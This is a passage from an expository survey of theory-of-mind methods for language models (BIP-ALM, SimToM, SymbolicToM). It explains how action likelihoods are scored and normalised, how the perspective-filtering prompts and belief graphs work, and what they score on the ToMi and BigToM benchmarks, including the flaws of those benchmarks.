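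The questions in the collection rarely expose this mistake. When the correct answer is that the person does not think the object is in a container, she has walked past that container and not gone back, so the inference is reasonable. The rule may even make these questions too easy. Before fine-tuning, BIP-ALM with LLaMA 2 got 96% of them right, but only about half of the questions where the correct answer was that she does think the object is there. We would expect this pattern from weak likelihoods and a rule that gives "yes" only when one particular place comes last out of several.

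Outside such a test, scoring the full list as well would be safer. If deleting the microwave from the list barely changes the likelihood of walking to the fridge, the action provides little evidence about the microwave.

### Actions that take several tokens

An action's score is the product of its tokens' probabilities, each below 1, so longer actions tend to get lower scores. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) encountered this problem in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice* when they used the language model LLaMA-7B to choose actions in a cooking game and a simulated household. In one situation the best action was "pick up the tomato", but its extra tokens put it at a disadvantage to "serve the dish".

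Tan and colleagues tried two corrections for an action's length, dividing its log-probability by the number of tokens or by the number of words. Dividing by tokens overcorrects, because once a model has produced the first part of a word, the rest is nearly certain. In their game, "chop" consists of the tokens "ch" and "op". The first typically had a probability of up to 0.20, and the second then had a probability of 0.90 to 0.99. If the two are 0.10 and 0.95, the probability of "chop" is 0.095, but averaging the log-probability over two tokens raises this to about 0.31, which is higher than the score of a one-token action with a probability of 0.20. Tan and colleagues prefer dividing by the number of words, which leaves "chop" at 0.095 because it is a single word.

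Length corrections are still common when a language model chooses the actions. *Grounding Multimodal LLMs to Embodied Agents that Ask for Help* (2025) divides by the number of tokens, and *MARFT* (2025), a framework for training several agents together, describes both corrections.

Inferring goals and beliefs requires no correction for length, because the observer compares the *same* action under two hypotheses. "Open microwave" has as many tokens when Emily wants a cupcake as when she wants a wine glass, so its length can't favour either hypothesis. Averaging over tokens weakens the evidence by replacing the true ratio r with its Nth root, where N is the number of tokens in the action. In the three-step example, if every action had three tokens, averaging would reduce the overall ratio from 10.7 to 2.2 and the posterior from 0.91 to 0.69.

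Summing each action's token log-probabilities, rather than averaging them, is the right default here. Averaging never changes which hypothesis is ahead when there is a single action, but it can when there are several actions of different lengths. Suppose a two-token action favours hypothesis A by a factor of 3, and a six-token action favours B by a factor of 4. Together they favour B by 4 to 3. After averaging, the factors are 1.73 for A and 1.26 for B, so A is ahead.

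Wording also affects the scores. Tan and colleagues found that "pick up the tomato" works better than "pick up tomato", because without the article the model gives "tomato" an extremely low probability. They also note that language models give higher probability to words already in the prompt, and suggest mentioning the relevant nouns several times to encourage the preferred actions.

That advice suits someone building an agent, but an observer should be wary of the effect. Deleting "microwave" from the belief list also removes one mention of the word from the prompt, which could lower the probability of "open microwave" just because the word is repeated less. In a search this may be harmless, since a model that copies a random name from the list acts much like a person who tries a random place on it. It would be a bigger problem for an action such as "grab plate", where the goal field has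 just supplied the word "plate". One way to check for the effect is to mention every place in both prompts, with a separate field for the places the person has ruled out.

The observer should at least keep the wording of the action and the layout of the prompt identical across hypotheses, so that an awkward phrase lowers the likelihood under each by roughly the same factor. An untuned model will assign "walktowards" a low probability whatever Emily wants, and most of that penalty cancels in the likelihood ratio.

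### Dividing by the feasible actions

A policy's probabilities add up to 1 over the actions available to the agent, whereas a language model spreads its probability over all possible text, including actions that are impossible in the scene, different wordings of the same action, and text that isn't an action at all. The available actions may get only a small share of the total, and this share can differ from one hypothesis to the next.

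To turn the scores into a policy, the program scores every feasible action and divides each probability by their sum. This is what Tan and colleagues do when they apply a softmax to the log-probabilities of the valid actions. It can reverse a ranking, as in this invented case:

| | Hypothesis A | Hypothesis B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the observed action as text | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Total for all feasible actions | 0.01 | 0.03 |
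| Probability after dividing | 0.20 | 0.10 |

The raw scores favour B by 1.5 to 1, but the normalised scores favour A by 2 to 1. Normalising divides each score by the total probability the model gives to feasible commands under that goal. This total is three times as high under B, perhaps because the name of that goal is more common in writing about kitchens. That has no bearing on what Emily is trying to do, so Bayes' rule should use the normalised scores.

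Normalising requires a complete list of feasible actions. The list must also be the same under both hypotheses, because what Emily can do depends on the state, not on what she wants. In the three-step example, the strongest evidence is that she closes the fridge. Suppose that, if she wants the apple, the probability of "grab apple" at that step is 0.85. If the program omits that action from the list, the likelihood of closing the fridge under the apple hypothesis rises from 0.05 to 0.05/0.15, or 0.33. Under the cupcake hypothesis it stays close to 0.60, since she would hardly ever take the apple. The likelihood ratio therefore drops from 12 to 1.8.

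Length matters here too, because the denominator sums over actions of many different lengths, and short commands will take up too large a share of it. The cleanest remedy is probably to give all commands a similar form and length where the scene permits.

*Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning* (2023), which scores actions in the same way, notes that each action requires its own pass through the model. For 36 steps and two hypotheses, scoring only the observed actions takes 72 passes, while scoring 20 feasible actions at each step takes 1,440. These passes can run in batches and reuse the computation for the shared prompt, so the total computation is manageable for a small model.

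Jin and colleagues write only that BIP-ALM obtains the likelihood from the model's output logits, which could mean a sum over tokens, an average, or a figure normalised over feasible actions. The script inverse_symbolic_planner.py in their released code carries out this step, so it is the first place to check when reproducing the ratios. If the ratios came from averages over three tokens, for example, the factor of 1.8 for closing the oven would correspond to an unaveraged ratio of nearly 6, and the published posteriors of 0.65 and 0.57 would understate the evidence.

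### Training the models on synthetic searches

A language model trained only on ordinary text may not predict well how a person searches a home, so Jin and colleagues fine-tuned two models to predict actions. They used GPT-J, with 6 billion parameters, and LLaMA 2, with 7 billion, both small even at the time.

The training data came from 1,000 synthetic videos made with the same simulator as the test questions. The team extracted 20,000 samples from the videos' records. Each sample's input is the true goal, state and belief at one moment, in the format of the scoring prompt, and its output is the action that followed. The data included no question-answer pairs, so the models were not trained to choose between two explanations of someone's behaviour, which BIP-ALM does with its formula.

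The team used LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. It replaces a weight matrix W with W + BA, where B and A are narrow matrices with far fewer entries than W. Training took about 20 hours for five passes through the data on a single A100, a graphics processor common in AI research. After that, each action takes only one pass through the model, which is why the method's name includes "accelerated".

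The instructions in a public fork of the released code differ from the paper. Their example command makes three passes through the data and includes settings for elastic weight consolidation, which penalizes changes to weights that were important for what the model had already learned. The published results might not depend much on either choice, but anyone replicating the work exactly would have to pick one version.

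Fine-tuning trains a model to give high probability to the action that actually followed, so with enough data its output should approach the frequency with which the simulated people take each action, given their goal and belief. These frequencies are the policy required for Bayes' rule. The model also learns the command format, so it gives less probability to other text and normalising should matter less. With both video and text, fine-tuning raised BIP-ALM's accuracy from 65.3% to 75.3% with GPT-J, and from 59.7% to 76.7% with LLaMA 2.

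But a planner generated the simulated people's actions, so a model fine-tuned on them learns to imitate that planner. Jin and colleagues also used the planner to decide which of two hypotheses was correct in each test question, through an "ideal observer" program that simulated what the person would do under each goal and belief. Part of the improvement may therefore come from learning how this particular planner behaves. Someone who wants to interpret real people in a different setting would ideally fine-tune on records of those people. That requires knowing their goals and beliefs at each step, which are automatically available in a simulator but not for real people.

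Fine-tuning also takes more compute as models get larger. Zhang and colleagues instead train a small model on the likelihood task and use it to adjust the scores of a much larger one, with up to 405 billion parameters. This method draws on the large model's broader knowledge of how people behave, but only the small model has to be trained on labelled actions.

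## Asking the model to take a character's perspective: SimToM

BIP-ALM uses ordinary code to track what a person has seen. SimToM, which Wilf, Lee and colleagues introduced in *Think Twice* (2023), has the language model do this using only prompts. It needs no simulator, action probabilities or training, so anyone with access to a chat model can try it in a few minutes.

SimToM is named after simulation theory, which philosophers such as Robert Gordon and Alvin Goldman have defended as an account of how people understand each other. On this account, we imagine having the other person's beliefs and desires, then work out what we would think or do in their place. Its main rival, theory-theory, holds that we apply general rules about minds, such as that people see what is in front of them unless something blocks the view. Wilf and colleagues don't take a side, but they borrow the order of simulation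 theory's two steps. Their perspective-taking is narrower, since it only restricts the information to what the character knows.

### The two steps

1. Give the model the story and ask which events the character knows about.
2. Give the model only those events and ask the question. The full story does not appear in this prompt.

In Wilf and colleagues' example, a woman fills a cup with steamed whole milk. While she isn't looking, a man replaces the milk with oat milk. She then adds cinnamon, which he doesn't see, and both of them see the customer receive the drink. The question is which latte the woman believes the customer got.

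The correct answer is whole milk with cinnamon. With a single prompt, models often answer oat milk with cinnamon, which is what the customer actually got. They often do this even with chain-of-thought prompting, which asks the model to reason step by step before answering. This is the same mistake as saying Sally will look in the box.

In SimToM, the first step should return that the woman fills the cup with whole milk, adds cinnamon and serves the drink. The second prompt then doesn't mention oat milk, so nothing in it supports that answer. If the question were about the man, the first step should keep the swap and drop the cinnamon, and the answer would be a plain oat milk latte.

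### BigToM, ToMi and the real prompts

Wilf and colleagues tested SimToM on two sets of questions. One was BigToM, which Gandhi, Fränken and colleagues presented in *Understanding Social Reasoning in Language Models with Language Models* (2023). Its stories follow a causal template: a character wants something, sees something and forms a belief, and then an event changes the situation. In one, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4 fill in 200 such templates, and combined the sentences in 25 ways to make 5,000 test items. The main questions are of three types:

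- Forward belief: given whether Noor saw the swap, what does she think is in the pitcher?
- Forward action: given whether she saw it, what will she do?
- Backward belief: given what she did next, but not whether she saw the swap, what does she think is in the pitcher?

Wilf and colleagues used the 800 forward questions and left out the backward ones to match the structure of their other benchmark, ToMi. ToMi's stories are variations on the Sally-Anne test, written from templates. They drew 1,000 ToMi questions, 100 from each of ten types, and gave each question two answer choices because models often named a room when the right answer was a container in that room. Random guessing would therefore score 50% on either benchmark.

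The prompts in the experiment gave the model more help than the short versions above. For ToMi, the filtering prompt included the rules that characters know about everything they do and everything that happens in the room they are in, but not what happens there after they leave. Following such rules is closer to theory-theory than to simulation. For BigToM, the prompt said that an unexpected event would occur. The model was to return the whole story if the last sentence showed the character noticing the event, and otherwise only the sentences before the event.

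In the latte story, that BigToM instruction would filter out something the woman did herself, because she adds the cinnamon after the swap. The mistake does no harm if both answer options include cinnamon, but it shows how closely the prompt depends on the template. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2024) make a similar objection to both prompts in *Perceptions to Beliefs*.

### Results on four models from 2023

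All the tests were zero-shot, meaning that the prompts contained no worked examples and the models had no training on the task. These are the percentages of false-belief questions that each model answered correctly:

| Model | ToMi: plain prompt | ToMi: chain-of-thought | ToMi: SimToM | BigToM: plain prompt | BigToM: chain-of-thought | BigToM: SimToM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B chat | 28.25 | 24.0 | 40.0 | 47.5 | 31.5 | 70.5 |
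| Llama 2 13B chat | 39.25 | 16.5 | 35.5 | 41.25 | 52.25 | 61.75 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 67.25 | 34.0 | 81.0 | 41.0 | 56.25 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4 | 25.5 | 74.25 | 87.75 | 89.0 | 93.25 | 92.0 |

The largest gain over the plain prompt was for GPT-4 on ToMi, where accuracy rose from 25.5% to 87.75%. Most of the gain came from first-order questions. With the plain prompt, GPT-4 got 99.5% of the first-order true-belief questions right but only 2% of the false-belief ones, so it was nearly always giving the object's real location. SimToM raised accuracy on the first-order false-belief questions to 95%.

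On second-order false-belief questions, SimToM scored 80.5%, below chain-of-thought at 85.5%, probably because it filters the story for only one character. If the question is where Anne thinks Sally will look, the first step returns what Anne knows, including that she moved the marble. The model still has to infer that Sally missed the move.

On BigToM, GPT-4 scored 3 points higher with SimToM than with the plain prompt, and about 1 point lower than with chain-of-thought. There was little room for improvement. GPT-4 had also written the stories, so Gandhi and colleagues checked whether this gave it an advantage by having Claude 2 write a second set. GPT-4 scored about as well on that set and outscored Claude 2. This makes a large advantage unlikely, although both sets use the same template.

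The Llama results are harder to interpret. These models often refused to answer, and refusals counted as errors, which helps explain the scores below 50%. SimToM's answering prompt for ToMi instructed these models not to answer that there was too little information. The plain prompt had no such instruction, so some of the improvement may come from fewer refusals rather than better reasoning about beliefs.

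The smaller Llama model's 23-point gain on BigToM came with a drop of nearly 16 points on true-belief questions, from 59.75% to 44%. A model that always chose the outdated belief would get every false-belief question right and every true-belief question wrong, so a gain on one type can't be judged without the score on the other. GPT-4 also lost 9 points on true-belief questions in ToMi, but its score over all questions still rose from 66.5% to 87.8%.

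SimToM's advantage over chain-of-thought is also much smaller when both methods include the rules about rooms, which tell the model who knows what. On ToMi's false-belief questions, GPT-3.5 scored 81% with SimToM and 34% with chain-of-thought, but it scored 78.75% with chain-of-thought when Wilf and colleagues added the rules to the prompt. Nearly all of SimToM's gain over chain-of-thought on these questions could therefore have come from the rules. Wilf and colleagues argue that the rules did not inflate SimToM's advantage, but this holds only for the comparison with the plain prompt, where the rules added about 4 points.

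### Where the bottleneck is

To find out which part of SimToM was doing the work, Wilf and colleagues ran four variants on GPT-3.5:

| Variant | ToMi, false belief | BigToM, false belief |
|---|---|---|
| SimToM | 81.0 | 70.5 |
| Both steps in one prompt | 58.75 | 50.75 |
| Generic two-step prompt: reason first, then answer | 31.75 | 37.25 |
| Filtering prompt tailored further to the benchmark, with worked examples | 85.5 | 90.5 |
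| Perspectives written by people | 96 | 96 |

Putting both steps in one prompt lowered scores by about 20 points on each benchmark. The instructions were nearly the same, but the full story was still in the prompt when the model answered. Splitting the task in two was not enough by itself, since the generic two-step prompt did worse than the plain prompt on both benchmarks.

For the last variant, four paid annotators who had not seen the question cut each story down to what the character knew. GPT-3.5 then got 96% of the false-belief questions right. Wilf and colleagues conclude that perspective-taking is the main obstacle, and that models with human-level perspective-taking could nearly solve both benchmarks.

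That reading is reasonable for false beliefs, but the second step is very easy once someone has filtered the story correctly. If Sally's version of events mentions only the basket, choosing between the basket and the box is basic reading comprehension. Even with human-written perspectives, GPT-3.5 scored only 82% over all ToMi questions. If it got every simple question about the object's location right, as it did with SimToM, it got only about 59% of the true-belief questions right. Better filtering can't help much with those questions, because the character has seen the relevant events. Flaws in ToMi may explain some of the errors.

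Filtering a story means identifying what the character perceived and removing everything else. Jung and colleagues tested these steps separately. Claude 3 Sonnet, a model from 2024, was about 89% accurate at listing who perceived each sentence of a ToMi story. But when they gave it the correct list together with the full story, it answered only 38% of the false-belief questions correctly. When a program used the same list to delete what the character had not perceived, the score rose to 99%. The model mainly had difficulty ignoring information that the list showed the character lacked. Psychologists call the ability to do this inhibitory control.

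GPT-3.5, the model used in Wilf and colleagues' variants, was much worse at working out who saw what. It listed perceivers with 58.5% accuracy on false-belief stories and 22.8% on true-belief ones. Both accounts may therefore be right, with weaker models failing at this step and stronger ones failing to ignore what the character didn't see.

Filtering errors can lead to wrong answers because the model can't recover a deleted event from the second prompt. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *PICTURE*, inspected GPT-3.5's filtering on 50 false-belief questions from ToMi. GPT-3.5 dropped events the character knew about in 30% of the questions and kept events the character didn't know about in 18%. In one story, Liam is in the front yard, where there is a radish in a crate. After he leaves, someone moves the radish to a bottle. The filtered version contained only Liam's arrival and departure, and GPT-3.5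 then wrongly chose the bottle.

SimToM does not always help stronger models. In tests by Jung and colleagues, GPT-4o answered 45% of ToMi's false-belief questions correctly with SimToM and 90% with a plain prompt. Comparisons of published results should also account for differences between versions of SimToM. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) places the model's notes on the character's perspective before the full story and tells the model to use only the notes, so the prompt still contains the information that SimToM was designed to remove.

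### Why filtering doesn't explain actions

SimToM needs the name of the character whose perspective the model should take. In the experiments, a program got this name by taking the first word of each BigToM story or the third word of each ToMi question, which works only because the templates are regular. The story must also contain everything relevant and make clear who saw what.

Real accounts rarely do this. Wilf and colleagues tried SimToM on 30 hand-picked questions about everyday texts, including a blog post about a love interest who had not replied to a message. These questions required the model to add information rather than remove it. It correctly guessed that the person might have been busy with schoolwork, but in other cases it invented premises with no basis in the text.

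Filtering suits forward reasoning well when the story makes clear who saw what. Removing the events Sally missed leaves a story in which her belief is true, so the model can answer as if the question were about the world.

Backward reasoning is harder for people too. In Gandhi and colleagues' tests, human participants correctly answered 82% of the true-belief and 72% of the false-belief questions that required it. Zero-shot GPT-4 answered both versions of a story correctly only 40% of the time, compared with at least 90% for forward belief questions.

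In one of these stories, Mei, a pearl diver, thinks that an oyster holds a pearl. An octopus opens the oyster, revealing that it is empty, and the story leaves out whether Mei noticed. In one version she dives to collect the oyster, and in the other she searches for a different one. Suppose she was equally likely to have noticed or not, and that she would dive for this oyster with probability 0.9 if she had not noticed and 0.1 if she had. Bayes' rule then gives a probability of 0.9 that she still thinks the oyster holds a pearl if she dives for it, and 0.1 if she searches elsewhere.

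SimToM's filtering prompt for BigToM would lose this evidence. The last sentence describes what Mei does but doesn't mention her noticing anything, so a model following the instructions literally would return only the sentences before the octopus arrives, removing her action too. The second prompt would then be identical in both versions, so the model would give the same answer to both, and that answer must be wrong in one of them.

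A better prompt would keep Mei's own actions, but the first step would still have to determine whether she saw the octopus, which is what the question is about. The model could infer this from her behaviour, but it would be reasoning backward without explicit hypotheses or action likelihoods.

Filtering is also not enough to answer questions about goals. Emily knows about everything she does, so a correct filter keeps her walk past the wine glass and her opening of the microwave. It would remove the cupcake she can't see, which is useful because hidden contents can distort BIP-ALM's scores. But inferring her goal still requires estimating how likely those actions would be if she wanted the cupcake and how likely they would be if she wanted the glass. Where no simulator records what a person saw, a SimToM-style prompt could draft the belief list, and a second model could score the actions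 against it.

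## Keeping a separate record of each character's beliefs: SymbolicToM

SimToM filters a story for only one character, so the model has to handle the rest of a second-order question by itself. Sclar, Kumar and colleagues (2023) introduced SymbolicToM in *Minding Language Models' (Lack of) Theory of Mind*. It instead keeps a separate record for every point of view a question might need, including what Anne thinks Sally thinks. Ordinary code keeps these records with help from a few language models, and the method requires no training on the task.

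In Sclar and colleagues' main example, Alice puts some celery in a basket and leaves the room. Bob stays and moves the celery to a box in the same room. In May 2023, the researchers asked GPT-3.5 where Bob thinks Alice will look for the celery when she returns. The model answered the box, and its explanation was that Bob would assume Alice expected to find the celery in its new location. The right answer is the basket, because Bob knows Alice was away when he moved the celery.

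### Updating the graphs

SymbolicToM stores each point of view as a graph. The nodes are people, objects, containers and rooms, and an edge between two nodes records a relation, such as the celery being in the basket. Each edge also stores the sentence it came from. One graph describes the true world. Every other graph describes the beliefs of one character or a chain of characters, such as what Bob thinks or what Bob thinks Alice thinks.

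The program reads the story one sentence at a time and does the following:

1. Find contradicted edges. A model trained to judge whether one statement contradicts another compares the new sentence with every edge in the true-world graph. "Bob then moves the celery to the box" contradicts the edge that puts the celery in the basket.
2. Add the resulting state. A language model states what is true after the action, here "The celery is in the box", and an extraction tool turns this into a new edge. The program adds only positive facts, so no edge ever says that the celery is *not* in the basket.
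3. Identify the witnesses. These are all the characters whose nodes connect to the new edge through some path in the graph.
4. Delete the contradicted edges from the true-world graph.
5. Update the witnesses' graphs. The program changes the graph for a chain only if every character in the chain is a witness. It also copies in whatever the true-world graph connects to those characters, so that someone who walks into a room learns who and what is there.

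SymbolicToM deletes edges after it searches for witnesses because characters can leave a room. When Alice leaves, the program has to delete the edge that connects her to the room, but it first needs that edge to tell that she and Bob both know she has left. Anyone rebuilding the method from the paper will still have to decide how to handle departures, because "Alice is no longer in the room" is a negative fact and adds no edge from which to search for witnesses.

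As described, step 5 deletes any belief that is missing from the part of the true-world graph connected to the character. Taken literally, this would make Alice forget everything about the kitchen when she walked into the garden. The version that Sclar and colleagues tested presumably deletes less, because it correctly answered questions about rooms the characters had left.

### The celery story

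This is where each graph puts the celery as the story goes on:

| Event | True world | Alice | Bob | Bob about Alice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice puts the celery in the basket | Basket | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| Alice leaves the room | Basket | Basket | Basket | Basket |
| Bob moves the celery to the box | Box | Basket | Box | Basket |

When Bob moves the celery, the new edge connects to the box, the box to the room and the room to Bob. Alice's node no longer connects to any of them, so Bob is the only witness. The program updates his graph but not the graph for Bob about Alice, because Alice, who is also in that chain, missed the event. The graph for Alice about Bob, which the table omits, also still places the celery in the basket, correctly, since Alice has no reason to think that Bob has moved anything.

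To answer the question, the program picks out the names in order, Bob and then Alice, and selects the matching graph. It rewrites the question as "Where is the celery?" An optional filter drops any edge that doesn't involve something named in the question. The program then collects the sentences attached to the remaining edges, in their original wording and order, and gives them to a language model with the new question. The resulting passage includes Alice putting the celery in the basket but not the move, so the model only has to find the celery's location in a short text.

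If the question is where Bob himself will search, the rewritten question is the same, but the passage comes from Bob's graph and the answer is the box.

### How the number of graphs grows

With two characters and second-order beliefs, the program needs four graphs besides the one for the true world. They record what Alice believes, what Bob believes, what Alice thinks Bob believes, and what Bob thinks Alice believes. Each further order of belief adds another name, which can be any of the characters, so the published algorithm keeps n^m graphs for n characters and beliefs up to order m. For five characters, that is 25 graphs at second order, 125 at third and 625 at fourth. Some are duplicates, since what Bob thinks Bob thinks is the same as what Bob thinks. Removing these leaves 425 graphs at fourth order.

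*EnigmaToM* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) gives a lower count, the sum of n!/(n − i)! for i from 1 to m, which is 205 for five characters at fourth order. This formula leaves out chains that return to the same person, such as what Bob thinks Alice thinks Bob thinks. Such chains are ordinary in negotiation and poker, so the higher count is more realistic.

Sclar and colleagues point out that the program could read the question first and build only the graph it needs, and that people also find deeply nested beliefs difficult. The growth in the number of graphs would therefore be a problem mainly for a system that had to be ready for any question at any time. EnigmaToM avoids the problem by keeping one graph for the true world and one for each character. To find what Bob thinks Alice thinks, it removes the events that Bob missed and then the events that Alice missed, so five characters need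 six graphs however many levels of belief the question involves.

### ToMi and its flaws

Sclar and colleagues tested SymbolicToM on ToMi, the benchmark that Wilf and colleagues later used for SimToM. Le, Boureau and Nickel introduced ToMi in 2019 in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Theory of Mind through Question Answering*. They meant it to be less predictable than ToM-bAbI, an earlier set of template stories so regular that a model could learn its surface patterns.

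Its story generator puts two characters in a room with an object in a container. In random order, one character moves the object to a second container and the other leaves. In some stories the second character also comes back or goes to another room. The generator then inserts up to two comings and goings by a third character, and up to two irrelevant statements about who likes or hates what. It discards surplus stories until it has equal numbers of stories with true beliefs, first-order false beliefs and second-order false beliefs. The questions ask about first-order and second-order beliefs, the object's real location and its original location.

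Even with this added noise, ToMi has only six kinds of sentence, each with fixed wording, and they can appear in a limited number of orders. Sclar and colleagues fine-tuned Curie, a small version of GPT-3, on 6,000 ToMi examples, and it scored 98.5%. Textual Time Travel, a specialised system also trained on ToMi, scored 92.3%.

The stories also often leave out where a container is. In one, Oliver and Ethan are in the front yard, Liam is in the kitchen, and an object is in a basket. Ethan goes to the kitchen, and Oliver then moves the object to another container. According to ToMi's answer key, Ethan still thinks the object is in the basket. Sclar and colleagues gave this story to 20 people, varying the nouns. 80% of the answers agreed with the key when Oliver moved a hat to a box, but only 20% did when he moved an apple to a pantry.

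People probably answered "pantry" because pantries are usually in or near kitchens, so Ethan would have seen Oliver put the apple there. They were reasoning about what Ethan could see, which is what the question is supposed to test. Twenty people are too few for precise percentages, but a difference this large is unlikely to be chance. Some of a model's "errors" on the original ToMi may therefore be sensible answers.

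Sclar and colleagues corrected this by adding sentences such as "The basket is in the front yard", and also fixed some wrong labels on second-order questions. Their results are for the corrected version, so they aren't directly comparable to scores on the original.

### Results on models from 2020 to 2023

The table shows the percentage of ToMi questions that each model answered correctly, first alone and then with SymbolicToM. Each figure comes from 100 questions.

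| Model | First-order false belief | Second-order false belief | Second-order true belief | Real location |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Davinci | 25 → 96 | 26 → 90 | 14 → 93 | 86 → 77 |
| GPT-3.5 | 66 → 95 | 9 → 87 | 2 → 99 | 100 → 98 |
| GPT-4 | 73 → 94 | 64 → 89 | 36 → 98 | 100 → 94 |
| LLaMA 13B | 67 → 86 | 77 → 62 | 53 → 70 | 48 → 87 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 67 → 95 | 39 → 90 | 76 → 100 | 63 → 13 |

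Most of the gains on questions about beliefs are very large. But LLaMA 13B got worse at second-order false beliefs, falling from 77% to 62%, although Sclar and colleagues describe improvements on all belief questions. The optional filter seems responsible, because the model scored 96% without it. The filter also lowered GPT-4's average over all six question types by about 4 points. GPT-4 averaged 99.5% with SymbolicToM but no filter, compared with 76% on its own. Some weaker models did better with the filter, perhaps because extra sentences distract them more easily.

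Flan-T5-XXL's accuracy on questions about real locations fell sharply, mostly because the model tended to name the room instead of the container when a passage mentioned only one container, as the filtered passages often did. ToMi counts that answer as wrong, so the drop has little to do with beliefs.

A later test with a newer model gave a similar result. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2025) report in *AutoToM* that GPT-4o scored 77.0% on the corrected ToMi by itself and 98.6% with SymbolicToM.

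### Stories with a different structure

A model can score well on ToMi by learning its story patterns, so Sclar and colleagues wrote three new kinds of story with the same types of sentence:

- Two rooms: the same two characters go through one false-belief story in one room and then another in a second room, with different objects.
- Three characters: one leaves before the object moves, another moves it and then leaves, and the third moves it again when alone.
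- Four containers: two characters move a single object three times between them, and one leaves after the first move.

These are the percentages of correct answers on 100 stories of each kind:

| Story | GPT-4 | GPT-4 with SymbolicToM | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 7B with SymbolicToM | Fine-tuned GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two rooms | 58 | 100 | 17 | 99 | 51 |
| Three characters | 62 | 100 | 17 | 92 | 68 |
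| Four containers | 97 | 100 | 17 | 88 | 32 |

The fine-tuned GPT-3 had scored 98.5% on ToMi itself, so it had evidently learned ToMi's stories rather than a general way to track beliefs. Even its 68% on the three-character stories is barely above the 67% it would get by always naming the object's first container, which is the right answer to four of the six second-order questions about each story.

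The two-room stories have a similar weakness. Both characters miss one of the two moves, and all the questions are second-order, so the right answer is always the container where the object started. A method biased towards old locations would get full marks. SymbolicToM probably doesn't have this bias, since it does well on ToMi's true-belief questions, but a better test would have mixed true-belief and false-belief questions.

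GPT-3.5 had the largest gains, from 1%, 0% and 48% to 100%, 100% and 99%. Its low starting scores came from refusals, such as replying that the text gave no information about where Bob thinks Alice searches for the celery. This inflates the improvement, because part of it came from getting the model to answer at all. A rewritten question like "Where is the celery?" gives the model much less reason to refuse than a question about what one person thinks another will do. Refusals probably also explain GPT-3.5's 2% and 9% on second-order questions in ToMi. Sclar and colleagues did not test the rewritten questions without the graphs, so their results don't show how much of the gain came from each.

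Sclar and colleagues also used the three-character stories to ask third-order questions, such as where the first character thinks the second thinks the first will search. With SymbolicToM, GPT-4's accuracy rose from 26% to 100%, although the program kept only second-order graphs. They suggest that these graphs already excluded most of what the characters could not know. The fine-tuned GPT-3 scored 76%, but the first container was the answer to six of the eight questions about each story, so the model could have scored 75% by always choosing it.

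### Paraphrased stories

For a harder test, Sclar and colleagues had GPT-3 paraphrase ToMi's fixed sentences and removed the paraphrases they judged wrong. The remaining paraphrases included 21 ways to say that someone entered a room, with verbs such as "sidle" and "slither". Textual Time Travel's average accuracy fell by 54 points, and the fine-tuned GPT-3's accuracy on false-belief questions fell by 40 points.

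Models with SymbolicToM lost accuracy too, though they still did much better on belief questions than the same models without it. The errors came from the component models. The contradiction detector sometimes failed to flag an outdated edge, and the extraction step sometimes produced the wrong new edge. A few of the paraphrases are also doubtful. For example, "approached the kitchen" is listed as a paraphrase of entering it, but someone who has approached a kitchen may still be outside.

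One mistake of this kind can reverse the answer. Suppose the story says that Alice "bolted from" the room, and the program fails to delete the edge between Alice and the room. Alice then counts as a witness when Bob moves the celery, so the graph of her beliefs and the graph of what Bob thinks she believes both place the celery in the box. The language model reads the passage correctly but gives the same wrong answer that GPT-3.5 gave without any graphs. As with BIP-ALM's belief lists, the remedy is to print the witnesses after each sentence and check them.

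Better components would prevent many of these errors. Sclar and colleagues say they could have used GPT-3 for more of the steps, but that it would have cost too much. That was a constraint of 2023, and current models would probably handle "bolted from" correctly.

### How much reasoning is left for the language model

SymbolicToM leaves very little of the reasoning about beliefs to the language models. The program determines who witnessed what, whose graph to use and which sentences to include in the model's input. The language models turn actions into facts, detect contradictions and read a short passage. This explains how LLaMA 7B, which scored 17% by itself, could reach 99% on the two-room stories, far above GPT-4's unaided 58%.

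Jeon and Lee class both SymbolicToM and SimToM as "event hiding", because the model never sees the events that the character missed and so doesn't have to ignore them. In SimToM the language model has to choose which events to hide, while in SymbolicToM a fixed rule makes most of those choices. A high score for SymbolicToM is therefore good evidence that the rule works on that kind of story, but almost no evidence that the language model can track beliefs.

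*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* uses the name SymbolicToM for a different method, in which the model writes its own belief tracker and then answers with the whole story still in the prompt. The scores it reports therefore do not apply to the original method.

### What the rules take for granted

The program processes sentences in the order they appear, so a flashback would overwrite newer facts with older ones. It also rewrites questions by picking out the names in order and removing them, which works every time on ToMi because all the questions follow templates. In informal trials, GPT-3 could do this rewriting from a single worked example, so the reliance on templates is probably easy to remove.

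The graphs are harder to generalise because they are built around the fixed actions and sentence forms of the ToMi benchmark, which don't suit open-ended stories or several people acting at once. Zhang, Jin and colleagues therefore ran SymbolicToM only on ToMi.

The graphs also keep only the latest beliefs. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2025) note in *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models* that once the program has deleted an edge, it can't list all the places where a character thought an object was during a story. An observer who wants to explain a whole sequence of actions needs that history. Saving a copy of each graph after every sentence would preserve it but use more memory.

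The most serious assumption is that characters witness an event exactly when they are present. Sclar and colleagues give the example that Anne can be in the USA without witnessing everything that happens there. A person can also be asleep in the room, or outside looking in. Suppose Sally watches through the window while Anne moves the marble out of the basket. SymbolicToM leaves Sally's graph unchanged because she is not in the room, so the graph wrongly shows her believing the marble is still in the basket. Adding Sally to the witnesses would correct her graph, but the program would also update its graph of what Anne thinks Sally believes, which should stay the same because Anne doesn't know Sally is watching. The program keeps only one list of witnesses for each event, so it can't represent someone who sees without being seen.

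Closed containers cause a similar problem. Sclar and colleagues describe ToMi's containers as opaque, but when someone enters a room, step 5 adds everything connected to the room to that person's graph, including what is inside the boxes. If the celery story continued with Alice coming back, her graph would put the celery in the box before she had looked. In Emily's kitchen, the cupcake connects to the microwave and the microwave to the room, so Emily's graph would include the cupcake's location as soon as she walked in. If she then opened the fridge first, her graph would not explain why, and SymbolicToM has no goals or action likelihoods that could be used to find an explanation.

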